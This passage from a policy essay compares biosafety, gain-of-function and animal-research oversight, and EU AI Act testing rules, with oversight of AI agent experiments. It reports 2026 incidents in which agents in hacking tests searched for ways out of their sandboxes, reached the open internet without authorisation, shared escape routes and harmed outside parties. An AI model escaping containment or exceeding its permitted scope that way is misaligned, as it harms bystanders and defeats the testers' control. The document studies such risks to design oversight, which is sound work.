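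The draft's reporting rule would also suit software. Under it, the failure of one barrier is an incident even when the next barrier seems to have held, so OpenAI's on-call staff would have had one day to report what they found on 27 June.

Containment is harder to copy because AI agents can search for a way out, which pathogens do not do. Pathogens escape through torn gloves, failed filters or infected workers, and engineers can list those routes and block each one. OpenAI's agents searched for routes that nobody had listed and told one another what they found. Biological containment, the use of organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory, also has no good equivalent in a hacking test. A biologist can often use a weakened bacterium without spoiling the study of the inserted gene, but making a model worse at hacking changes the ability that the testers want to measure.

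A biosafety level is also a physical standard, so an inspector can check it by measuring the airflow, testing the filters and trying the doors, and the building will probably be much the same the following month. NIH certifies level 4 laboratories and inspects them periodically. A sandbox can change with one line of configuration, so an annual certificate would be weak evidence about today's run. Inspectors could instead check that testers carry out isolation checks like those Anthropic now requires. Even a correctly configured sandbox may fail against a better model, whereas a laboratory that can hold the tuberculosis bacterium this year can probably hold it next year.

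The same difficulty affects any decision to relax the rules. Tests on a fragment of the foot-and-mouth virus remain informative because the fragment stays the same, but a clean record with one AI model is much weaker evidence about its successor, as AISI learned with internet access.

The rule on outside members would also need rethinking. Two people from the surrounding community can speak for those who live near a laboratory, but an agent on the internet can affect people far away from it. Two residents of San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, would have had no special reason to speak for Hugging Face or for the Australian agency that runs Medicare.

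## Oversight of gain-of-function research

Biosafety committees mostly decide how a laboratory should contain an organism. For a small group of experiments, American officials have also asked whether anyone should do them at all. Since 2011 the government has tried a funding pause, a case-by-case review, a broader policy that never took effect and, in July 2026, a ban on federal funding.

Broadly, gain of function is any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Such changes happen constantly in nature, and biologists often make them on purpose. The policy dispute is about the few experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or get past immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) warns that officials and journalists use so many overlapping terms for this work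 that people may not know what a given policy covers.

Gain-of-function research overlaps with dual-use research of concern, which is life-sciences work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misuse to threaten public health or national security. Instructions for making a vaccine-resistant virus could qualify even if the virus never left the lab. Dual-use rules are meant to address this kind of later misuse, which an IRB has to ignore.

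### The ferret experiments and the funding pause

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble human ones. H5N1 had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all had caught it from birds.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the work. In March 2012 it reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, backing publication of one paper unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared that year. The viruses already existed, so the board was deciding only who could read about them. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year, and the government announced new rules in February 2013, according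 to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Accidents at federal laboratories, unrelated to the ferret studies, then added to the worry. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. A month later, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found viable smallpox in a cold room. In October the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

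The number of projects paused is uncertain. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives 21, while the Congressional Research Service (2025) gives 18, seven of which later received exemptions.

### Four projects

In 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review process called P3CO, short for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight. HHS was the only department to set up such a process. It covered proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning a pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, and that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent. It did not cover surveillance, vaccine production or pathogens found in nature.

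An agency that wanted to fund such a proposal had to refer it to a review group at HHS. The group asked whether the potential benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the question equally well, and whether the laboratory could do the work safely. The agency did not have to follow the group's recommendation.

By July 2025 the group had received four projects, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Three became acceptable for funding after researchers changed or removed parts of the work, and the fourth was not funded. For two of the four, the reviewers proposed changes but found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same question.

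The number may be so small because experiments of this kind are rare, but agencies may also have failed to refer some. The review group could examine only what an agency sent it, and HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear, but NIH's infectious disease institute had written extra guidance telling staff to include doubtful cases.

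A dispute over coronavirus research in Wuhan shows how much can depend on a rule's wording. In a project with NIH funding, researchers modified a bat coronavirus by giving it spike proteins, which help a virus enter cells, from other coronaviruses. The modified virus could infect human cells. Critics argued that the pause and later P3CO should have covered the project. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither applied.

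Outsiders could not judge the reviewers, because HHS did not publish their names or qualifications. Officials told GAO that staff had faced threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. Those threats may justify withholding names, but not the review group's mix of expertise. GAO could not establish whether the group had the skills it needed. In 2023 GAO recommended that HHS share more about the group's make-up and how the group applied its criteria, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

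P3CO also covered only research that HHS funded. *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that in 2022 Boston University said a disputed study it had conducted fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the private sector conducts about a quarter of American research on human pathogens.

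### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In 2022, the advisory board drafted rules that would have extended review to pathogens that kill few of the people they infect but spread very widely, as the Covid virus does (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2022). In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a final version that combined P3CO and the dual-use rules into a single system. One category covered dual-use research on a longer list of agents, and the other covered work that enhanced pandemic pathogens. Both the institution and the funding agency had to review work in the second category, and sometimes the agency's department reviewed it too.

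Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted how little the government would tell the public about risky experiments.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required OSTP to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order also called for suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime, and for a strategy on research that is not federally funded. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days after the order and suspended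 existing projects in June.

The 120 days ran out in early September with no new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay was "very disappointing". The replacement policy took more than 14 months. Until then, laboratories had to obey a suspension without a final definition of what it covered.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

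The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by two tests. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules;
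- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it;
- making the agent resist useful treatments or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- producing or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Dangerous information can also count.

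| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Possible after independent review confirms that the work stays outside the prohibited category |
| Research abroad that involves a country, institution or person "of concern" | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Possible after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

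Earlier dual-use rules started from a list of agents and toxins, which had 15 entries in the 2014 version. The new policy has no list. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment, so whether the policy covers an experiment depends almost entirely on a judgement about consequences. A list misses new pathogens until someone adds them, and HHS hesitated to add the Covid virus to its list of regulated agents because the paperwork would have burdened clinics during the pandemic. But anyone can check a list, even when competent virologists disagree about what an experiment might do to the health system.

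The ferret experiments aimed to make bird flu spread between mammals, which matches the outcomes on transmissibility and host range. In 2018 the P3CO group reviewed two projects that made bird flu viruses more transmissible, and both continued. Under the current rules, a federal agency almost certainly could not fund either project.

### Review, reporting and penalties

The principal investigator, who leads the project, first decides whether the work meets either gain-of-function definition and must state this in writing before applying for federal money. If it might, the investigator and an institutional review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis. The entity needs at least five members with relevant scientific knowledge and no conflicts of interest. Institutions are encouraged, but not required, to include local people, whereas an IBC must have two outside members.

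If an agency is considering the proposal, the investigator and the entity write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the prohibited category. A single national body then reviews both and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days if possible. Emergencies and national security can justify a faster review, which has a target of 30 days. The agency makes the final decision. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would instead create a security board whose vote would decide whether the agency could fund the project.

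Much therefore depends on the first answer from an investigator who wants the grant. The institution must certify the application, and the funding agency must look for cases the investigator missed. The national body may also audit up to 25% of the negative statements each year, but it has no required minimum, so it could audit none and still comply.

The policy does better on secrecy. The national body must publish its recommendations every year, with sensitive details removed. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not specify who receives the names, but *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page about the policy from the federal preparedness agency (ASPR), calls the body "public-facing".

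If an ongoing project may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such duty to stop on 27 June.

Institutions that receive federal life-sciences funding must also report, once a year, relevant work paid for by others. This requirement is broader than P3CO, but it does not ban the work. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, companies that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and it warns that refusing may hurt their chances of federal funding later. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

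Researchers or institutions can lose their current funding for violations and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance material to the government's decision to pay, so those who falsely certify compliance could be sued for fraud. The penalties cover deliberate false statements, but they can also apply to a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous research. The definition of such research leaves plenty of room for misjudgement, so researchers could be penalized for honest mistakes.

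Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities. It is unclear which institutions need one. CITI Program, a provider of research compliance training, points out that one part of the policy requires a review entity only at institutions whose research has gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at any institution that receives federal life-sciences funding.

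### Where AI comes in

The policy does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. If a team uses software to design a new pathogen, the policy applies only when someone proposes to make it. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology are being combined. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the direct ban on funding for laboratory work.

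The dividing line between computational and laboratory work makes some sense for biology, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until a laboratory builds it, though the design may still be dangerous information. It would not work for AI agents, because a hacking test is purely computational and its side effects can still reach a company's servers.

### Scientists' objections and the government's reply

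Scientists who disagree about gain-of-function research have complained about the same vagueness. Lipsitch said the policy could be implemented in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the aim is to discourage any research connected with infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology argued that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP News that the country should instead spend money on safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

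*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) quotes Brenna Doran, an infection-prevention consultant, asking what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. Anyone proposing a board for AI experiments should be able to answer both questions.

ASPR defends the policy as one clear standard replacing several "complex and subjective" ones, and says it is not meant to impede basic or applied research. In HHS's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. calls the earlier oversight weak, and NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya says the overwhelming majority of biomedical research is beneficial. The policy allows work on vaccines and other countermeasures, and under one of its footnotes, reviewers should weigh the benefit of that work against the possible harm.

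One standard is easier to find than four, but this one is unclear about which work is banned. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is banned, while work that "could potentially" lead to one can go to review. The policy explains that an outcome has the potential to occur if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but it never defines a substantial risk. P3CO had the same problem with "reasonably anticipated", and the stakes are higher now because "substantial risk" determines whether work is banned or reviewed. Agencies could resolve much of this ambiguity with worked examples. Gronvall's suspicion about motive is harder to support, since the policy protects a good deal of infectious disease research.

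The evidence on benefits does not settle whether a ban was right. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said gain-of-function research had advanced knowledge of pathogens. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. No source GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from the research, though one expert considered the Covid pandemic such a case "beyond a reasonable doubt". A ban can still be reasonable when the worst outcome is a pandemic, but its supporters have to rely more on possible harm than on proven harm.

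### Borelli's comparison with AI

Joe Borelli, a consultant and former minority leader of the New York City Council, thinks AI is heading the same way. In *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, published in the Washington Examiner on 30 August 2026, Borelli calls that summer's AI incidents the technology's own "lab leaks". Borelli opposes anything as extreme as the gain-of-function ban, but wants the government to extend an existing order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally, and to require companies to report adverse incidents. Borelli says the country might eventually need speed limits on AI development, and thinks these would require an agreement with China.

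Some of the history in the article is wrong or overstated. The July policy was not an executive order, and the origin of Covid is still in dispute. Gain-of-function research also had some safeguards. From 2017, HHS had sensible criteria and a group to apply them, but the group reviewed only four projects, and the public could see very little of its work. An AI board could fail in the same way if it had a good protocol form but received almost no protocols to review.

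Gain-of-function research closely resembles AI agent experiments in who bears the risk. A flu experiment can endanger people who have never heard of it, as OpenAI's test did at Hugging Face. In both fields, the people running the experiment are usually the first to decide whether it is dangerous. They can answer honestly and be wrong, as Anthropic and Irregular would have been.

The comparison with gain-of-function research fits less well for what the experiment does. The ferret researchers gave a virus an ability it lacked, whereas an evaluation mostly measures abilities a model already has, even when testers switch off its safeguards. Training is closer to gain of function because it can give a model new skills or, as with OpenAI's research model, make it more persistent. A policy modelled on gain-of-function rules could therefore restrict the tests that reveal a dangerous ability but not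 the training that created it.

An escaped AI agent can also be easier to stop than an escaped pandemic virus, which keeps spreading after the laboratory closes. AISI's agents stopped when it ended its runs, within an hour of noticing the problem, although the accounts and messages they had left behind still needed attention. Stolen data is harder to recall, and agents would be harder to stop if they could copy themselves to other machines and keep running there. But the experiments behind the 2026 incidents could be stopped, so the case for prohibition is weaker for them than for research on pandemic viruses. Their benefits are also easier to identify, because a developer can use the result of a hacking test to decide which safeguards a model needs.

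Tying oversight to federal funding would work poorly for AI agent experiments. Funding conditions miss perhaps a quarter of human pathogen research, but they would miss almost all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of their own models. Copying the 2026 policy would place the heaviest duties on universities and mostly just encourage voluntary compliance by the companies whose agents caused the harm.

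It might be easier to define which experiments need review in AI than in virology. Researchers often run an experiment to find out whether a mutation will make a virus more transmissible, so to apply a rule based on that outcome they would need to know the answer in advance. Nobody can predict an agent's behaviour perfectly either, but a rule for AI could be based on facts about the setup that testers can check beforehand. P3CO's question about safer alternatives would apply to AI with little change.

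Experience with biological research supports Borelli's call for compulsory reporting more strongly than the rest of the proposal. The Congressional Research Service notes that no single repository collects reports of laboratory incidents, which makes it harder to estimate how often a pathogen might escape. AI testing has already produced enough incidents to learn from, but outsiders know about them largely because the organisations chose to look for them and publish what they found. A report on the first unauthorised internet access in May could have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask questions before July.

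Review boards for AI experiments should not adopt the penalty in gain-of-function policy for failing to recognise dangerous research. Anthropic searched its old records voluntarily and later found that its first search had missed an incident. If a company could lose five years of funding or access over a late discovery, its safest course would be to search less. The confidential reporting of near misses in NIH's draft biosafety policy is a better model.

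## Animal research committees and how consistently they decide

The public could learn very little about how the gain-of-function reviewers reached their decisions. Researchers have studied animal research committees much more closely and found that two committees reading the same plan often disagree. Their powers to refuse a project outright and to keep checking it after it starts are still worth copying.

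### What an IACUC can do

In 1985, after exposés of abuse at several federally funded laboratories, Congress and the Public Health Service (PHS) required research institutions to set up institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs). The committees work under two sets of rules. The regulations in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* implement the Animal Welfare Act, which binds companies as well as universities, whether or not they receive federal funding. NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) applies to PHS-funded work.

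Under the Act, a committee needs at least three members, including a veterinarian responsible for the institution's animals and one outsider. The PHS policy raises the minimum to five and adds a practising animal researcher and someone whose main concerns are not scientific, such as a lawyer or a member of the clergy. One person can serve as both the non-scientist and the outsider. The outsider cannot be a close relative of anyone at the institution, and the Animal Care Resource Guide's *IACUC Membership* (1997) also rules out anyone who uses laboratory animals elsewhere. By the same standard, someone who runs agent evaluations at a rival company would not count as an outsider on an AI board.

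A research protocol must list the species and approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them, a full description of the procedures and the steps to limit pain. Every committee member receives a list of proposed projects, and any member can send a project to a meeting of the full committee, where approval needs a majority of the quorum present. If no one asks for a full review, the chair designates at least one qualified member, who can approve the project, require changes or send it to the full committee, but cannot refuse it alone.

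Officials at the institution may add their own review, but they may not approve animal work that the committee has not approved. Neither the Zurich committee nor OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a binding veto like this.

The committee inspects the animal facilities and reviews the whole programme at least every six months, and its reports must include any minority views. If the institution misses its deadline for fixing a serious deficiency, the committee must report this within 15 business days to the Agriculture Department's inspection service and any federal funder. Researchers need approval before making a significant change, and each project needs a complete new review at least every three years. *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews* found that about 3% to 4% of repeat reviews lapsed at Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2015.

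An IACUC can also suspend a project that departs from the protocol it approved. This rule would suit agent experiments well, because an agent that takes over a machine outside its scope has departed from its protocol. But suspension requires a majority vote at a meeting, which would be too slow for these experiments.

### The three Rs

In 1959 William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles for humane experiments, now known as the three Rs. Each has a fairly direct equivalent for experiments with AI agents.

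| Principle | In animal research | For an agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Use another method instead of animals wherever feasible | Could a simulation answer the question, with no route to live systems? |
| Reduction | Use the fewest animals that still give a valid result | Would fewer runs be enough? |
| Refinement | Change the procedure to avoid unnecessary harm | Could the agent do the task with less reach, such as a short list of permitted sites? |

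Russell and Burch put replacement first. American regulations are weaker on this point. They require investigators to consider alternatives to painful procedures and to describe in writing how they searched for them, but generally do not let the committee prescribe research methods.

Replacement can work for agents. AISI's investigators used a simulation to study Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders without involving a real maintainer. A simulation is less useful if the agent recognises it and behaves differently, so testers would need to check for that.

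Reduction lowers the risk of side effects, but too few runs can miss the behaviour being studied. If one in 10,000 independent runs caused a side effect, cutting *ExploitGym*'s 6,286 runs to 1,000 would lower the chance of at least one side effect from 47% to about 10%. A team looking for a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 100 runs give only a 63% chance. A reviewer should therefore ask how many runs the question requires before cutting any. Attempts at impossible tasks are the easiest to cut because they produce little information.

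Making each animal suffer less (refinement) can conflict with using fewer animals (reduction). In a Swedish study of 47 committee members, some would accept using more animals if each suffered less, but about a third would not. Someone testing AI agents might similarly replace one 24-hour run with a dozen two-hour runs. This would give each agent less time to stray, but it would involve more agents and the test would no longer measure persistence.

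Animal committees tend to reverse Russell and Burch's order. In *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 studies and found that committees discussed refinement most and replacement least. Members in one survey said they searched thoroughly for alternatives, but transcripts and application forms from other studies showed only sporadic attention to them. Milford and colleagues suggest that familiarity is part of the reason committees favor refinement, since veterinarians know about pain relief and housing, and many scientists consider refinement the most achievable of the three. A board made up of agent researchers could make the same mistake by discussing monitors and time limits without asking why the agent needs internet access.

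The three Rs protect the animals used in an experiment, while the questions in the table protect people outside it. A separate proposal would apply something like an IRB to the AI systems themselves, partly in case some of them can be harmed and partly to give future systems reason to trust human offers. Possible measures include letting a model refuse a small share of experiments, monitoring it for signs of distress, and telling it afterwards that a frightening scenario was not real. These measures would not by themselves protect bystanders, since a model that willingly took part in a hacking test could still break into a stranger's server. Conversely, a test in a sealed sandbox could deceive and distress a model without affecting anyone else. A board could look after both interests, but it would need separate criteria for each.

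### Would another committee have agreed?

The most direct test of IACUC decisions is Plous and Herzog's *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research* (2001). Fifty randomly sampled committees each supplied three animal-behaviour protocols they had recently reviewed, and another committee in the sample reviewed each protocol again. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated, and when one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Reviewers also found serious faults in 61% of the 150 protocols: a plan that was hard to understand, a poor design, or an unconvincing case for the type and number of animals.

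The study is better evidence that outsiders judged the protocols more harshly than colleagues did than that the committees decided at random. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the home committees had approved 98% of their own protocols. On a simple count of approvals and refusals, that is about three refusals out of 150, which left very little variation for a second committee to match.

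Later that year, *Science* published the pair's response to comments on the study (listed in Plous, *Articles and Chapters*). People still disagree about the cause. Rice (2011) concludes in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* that home committees favoured their own researchers. A more innocent explanation is that committees follow different procedures, and that a home committee may know the laboratory and be able to question the team.

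To examine the procedural explanation, Plous and Herzog compared individual reviewers' ratings of each protocol. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, reports that they found significant disagreement among reviewers on every aspect except expected pain, the only one for which reviewers had detailed criteria. Procedure therefore cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

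An older study also suggests that favouritism doesn't explain all the disagreement between committees. In 1989 Rebecca Dresser sent four invented protocols to 32 American committees, so no committee was judging a colleague's work. The committees generally agreed that the protocols needed changes to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether the use of animals was justified.

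Both studies found the most agreement about harm to the animals. An AI board could apply this finding by defining levels of network access and listing what counts as a side effect, instead of asking members whether a test seems "too risky". Agreement would not make the criteria right, just as AISI's consistency in allowing open internet access in its hacking tests did not make that access safe.

A committee's membership probably also affects its decisions. Hansen and colleagues, who include staff of the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, obtained the membership lists of IACUCs at 21 leading American research institutions. On average, 67% of members were animal researchers and 10% were unaffiliated with the institution. About 93% of the chairs were animal researchers. The researchers could outvote everyone else, and many would later need their colleagues' approval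 for their own projects.

Adding outsiders to committees would not necessarily lead them to refuse more applications. Hansen and colleagues report that half of a Swedish committee must be laypeople and animal welfare experts without ties to the institution, yet Swedish committees have also approved the great majority of applications. The membership study did not test whether committees with more researchers approved more protocols.

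Newer research has not resolved the problem. Milford and colleagues think committees may have become more reliable on refinement, but they still found unclear reasoning about why an experiment justified using animals. None of the studies they reviewed explained why committees differ. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review of IRB, IBC, and IACUC applications* (2026) cites the same review as finding no standard method for judging whether an experiment is acceptable.

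Committees also tend to neglect scientific quality. A Swiss team checked 1,277 applications for seven basic measures against bias and stated its conclusion in the title of its paper, *Authorization of Animal Experiments Is Based on Confidence Rather than Evidence of Scientific Rigor*. In the United States, the rules do not clearly require committees to assess scientific validity. A badly designed experiment harms animals for no benefit, and an agent test with a faulty scorer can likewise expose outsiders to risk without producing a meaningful result.

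Pippin, Bailey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals* that funders and journals should not treat IACUC approval as proof that research meets ethical standards beyond the legal minimum. They wrote the paper with an advocacy group for alternatives to animal research. Companies would be tempted to present an AI board's approval as this kind of proof after an incident.

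England looks for inconsistency among its 67 committees for research on people by having several of them review the same project. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes the scheme, in which the organisers compare the committees' minutes. Trace and Kolstoe propose a score based on how many of the issues raised in an exercise belong to its main themes. AI boards could run the same exercise with old protocols whose outcomes they already know. If several boards read AISI's July plan and only one asked about the open internet connection, the organisers would have found a weakness in the boards' reviews without putting anyone at risk.

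### Delay and cost

IRBs have a worse reputation for delay than IACUCs do. Rice, a physician who wants to do more research on people, describes getting animal work approved and largely completed in the time it takes an IRB to approve one protocol. The essay gathers its evidence to support a complaint, but some of the studies it cites are striking:

- In a study of cancer care, boards at Harvard, the research organisation RAND and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the plan. Of the boards at 65 participating institutions, 20 still required changes to the protocol, with delays of more than a year. Six told the researchers to get active consent from a patient's doctor before contacting the patient, which severely limited recruitment.
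- In a trial of treatment for Parkinson's disease, local review cost more than $100,000 and produced no substantive change to the protocol. About three-quarters of the changes to the consent form consisted of standard institutional wording.

These figures mostly measure the burden of sending one plan to many boards. They are weaker evidence against a single competent review. The revised Common Rule now requires most federally funded studies that run at several American sites to use one board. An agent evaluation can also involve several organisations, such as a developer and an outside tester. One board with authority over both would avoid duplicate reviews and could check how their systems connect, which Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood.

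Institutions create some of the burden of review themselves. The *2018 Animal Research Survey Report* (2018) from COGR, an association of research universities, notes that some institutions require researchers to renew protocols every year when the rules do not. Several use the renewals to monitor work after approval, a reasonable aim they could pursue with less paperwork.

Workload also limits how carefully a committee can read protocols. Seoul National University's IACUC handles about 1,000 protocols a year with 15 members, nine extra reviewers and two administrative staff, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. If each protocol had one reader, each of the 24 members and reviewers would read about 42 a year. An AI developer that sent every small evaluation to a board could easily create the same problem.

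American funders let scientists apply for a grant before getting IACUC approval so that committees would not have to review projects that never received money. In a survey cited by Varga, 59% of respondents saw no reduction in workload. Committee members may also find it harder to refuse a project that already has funding. An AI board would face similar pressure if it saw a protocol only after the company had reserved the computers and announced a release date.

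Software could take over some of the checking. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh tested AI models from OpenAI and Google on finding common errors in animal protocols before human experts read them. The models had trouble interpreting tables, including those that classify pain and drugs. Even a reliable version would mainly save reviewers from chasing missing information, and they would still have to make the harder judgements.

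### How much harm committees prevent

A committee can be slow and inconsistent and still prevent enough harm to be worth having. Varga found 19 studies of animal committees and concluded that "we know almost nothing" about how well they protect animals. Most of the studies were about who sat on the committees or how they reached decisions. The few about outcomes measured the number of approvals or whether researchers followed the committee's rulings.

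According to Varga's review, Swedish committees approved 18.1% of applications between 1989 and 2000 only after changes, and most of the changes they requested were refinements. Some committees had already approved an earlier version of the same project and could improve it at renewal. These changes probably spared some animals pain, but nobody measured how much.

Approval rates do not show how carefully a committee reviews protocols. A committee that approves almost everything may be careless, or researchers may write better protocols because they know the committee will read them. Members' own opinions do not help much either. In one American survey, 98% of respondents believed their committee advanced animal welfare, but Hansen and colleagues cite federal audits and inspection reports which found that institutional animal care and use committees (IACUCs) frequently approved protocols that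 did not meet federal standards.

Varga suggests measuring the animals' suffering. Since 2013, European rules have required researchers to classify a procedure's expected severity in advance and report its actual severity afterwards, so a committee can at least compare the two. An agent protocol could list every outside system the agent should contact, and the board could compare that list with the network logs. Network contacts are easier to measure than suffering, but the logs would miss harm that happened elsewhere, such as someone later misusing stolen credentials.

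Agent researchers can also test a board's changes directly, which animal researchers can rarely do. They could run the same agent many times in a closed simulation, under both the original and revised protocols, and count how often it acted outside its permitted scope. Anthropic came close to this when it replayed its research model's run with an option to quit. The comparison would work only for dangers that someone had thought to simulate, and only if the agent behaved much as it would in the real system.

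## What the law says about testing AI outside the laboratory

The European Union already requires advance approval for some tests of AI. Under the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, a company that wants to test certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions must first send its plan to a public authority. Unlike the Common Rule, this requirement applies no matter who pays for the research. But legislators were thinking of products such as software for ranking job applicants, and the rule would probably not have covered any of the agent tests that went wrong in 2026.

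### The research exemption

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they reach the market or go into service. The research must still comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules, and the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". ETO, a technology policy research group, reproduces the article in its database.

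The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale. If a developer runs the same hacking test on a model before and after releasing it in Europe, Article 2(8) exempts only the first test. A separate exemption covers systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act's recitals explain the law but are not binding. One calls for all research to follow "recognised ethical and professional standards" but does not specify who should check, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI.

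The European Commission's *Article 3* defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment", to gather data for checking that the system meets the Act's requirements. The intended purpose is the use that the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

### How Articles 60 and 61 work

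A company might want a few employers in one EU country to try out its software for ranking job applicants. The EU AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, along with uses in policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* gives the current rules for testing such systems. Since amendments in July 2026, the rules have also covered AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

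The company first writes a testing plan that sets out the test's aims and methods, where and for how long it will run, which people it will involve and how the company will monitor it. The company sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, which must approve both the plan and the test. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat both as approved, unless national law rules that out.

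Approval by silence protects companies from slow regulators, but it also lets a plan go ahead when nobody has read it. It would be a bad fit for agent experiments, because an authority with few security specialists would find the unusual protocols hardest to assess, and those would be the most likely to be approved simply because the deadline had passed. The NIH rule that makes unforeseen experiments wait would be safer.

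The test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months without new approval if it first notifies the authority and explains why. That length is reasonable for a hiring tool that stays the same, but AISI's experience with open internet access suggests that it would be too long for agents if testers could switch to a more capable model during the test.

The company and the employers must also agree in writing on who is responsible for what. Anthropic and Irregular could have used an agreement like this to settle which of them had to check the internet connection.

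Job applicants must give informed consent before they take part. *Article 61*, the consent rules as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires clear information about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and can ask the company to delete their data. Testers may skip consent only in law enforcement, when asking for it would prevent the test, and the test must still have no negative effect on the people concerned. The Linux and Reddit researchers also argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, but the Act does not allow that exception outside law enforcement.

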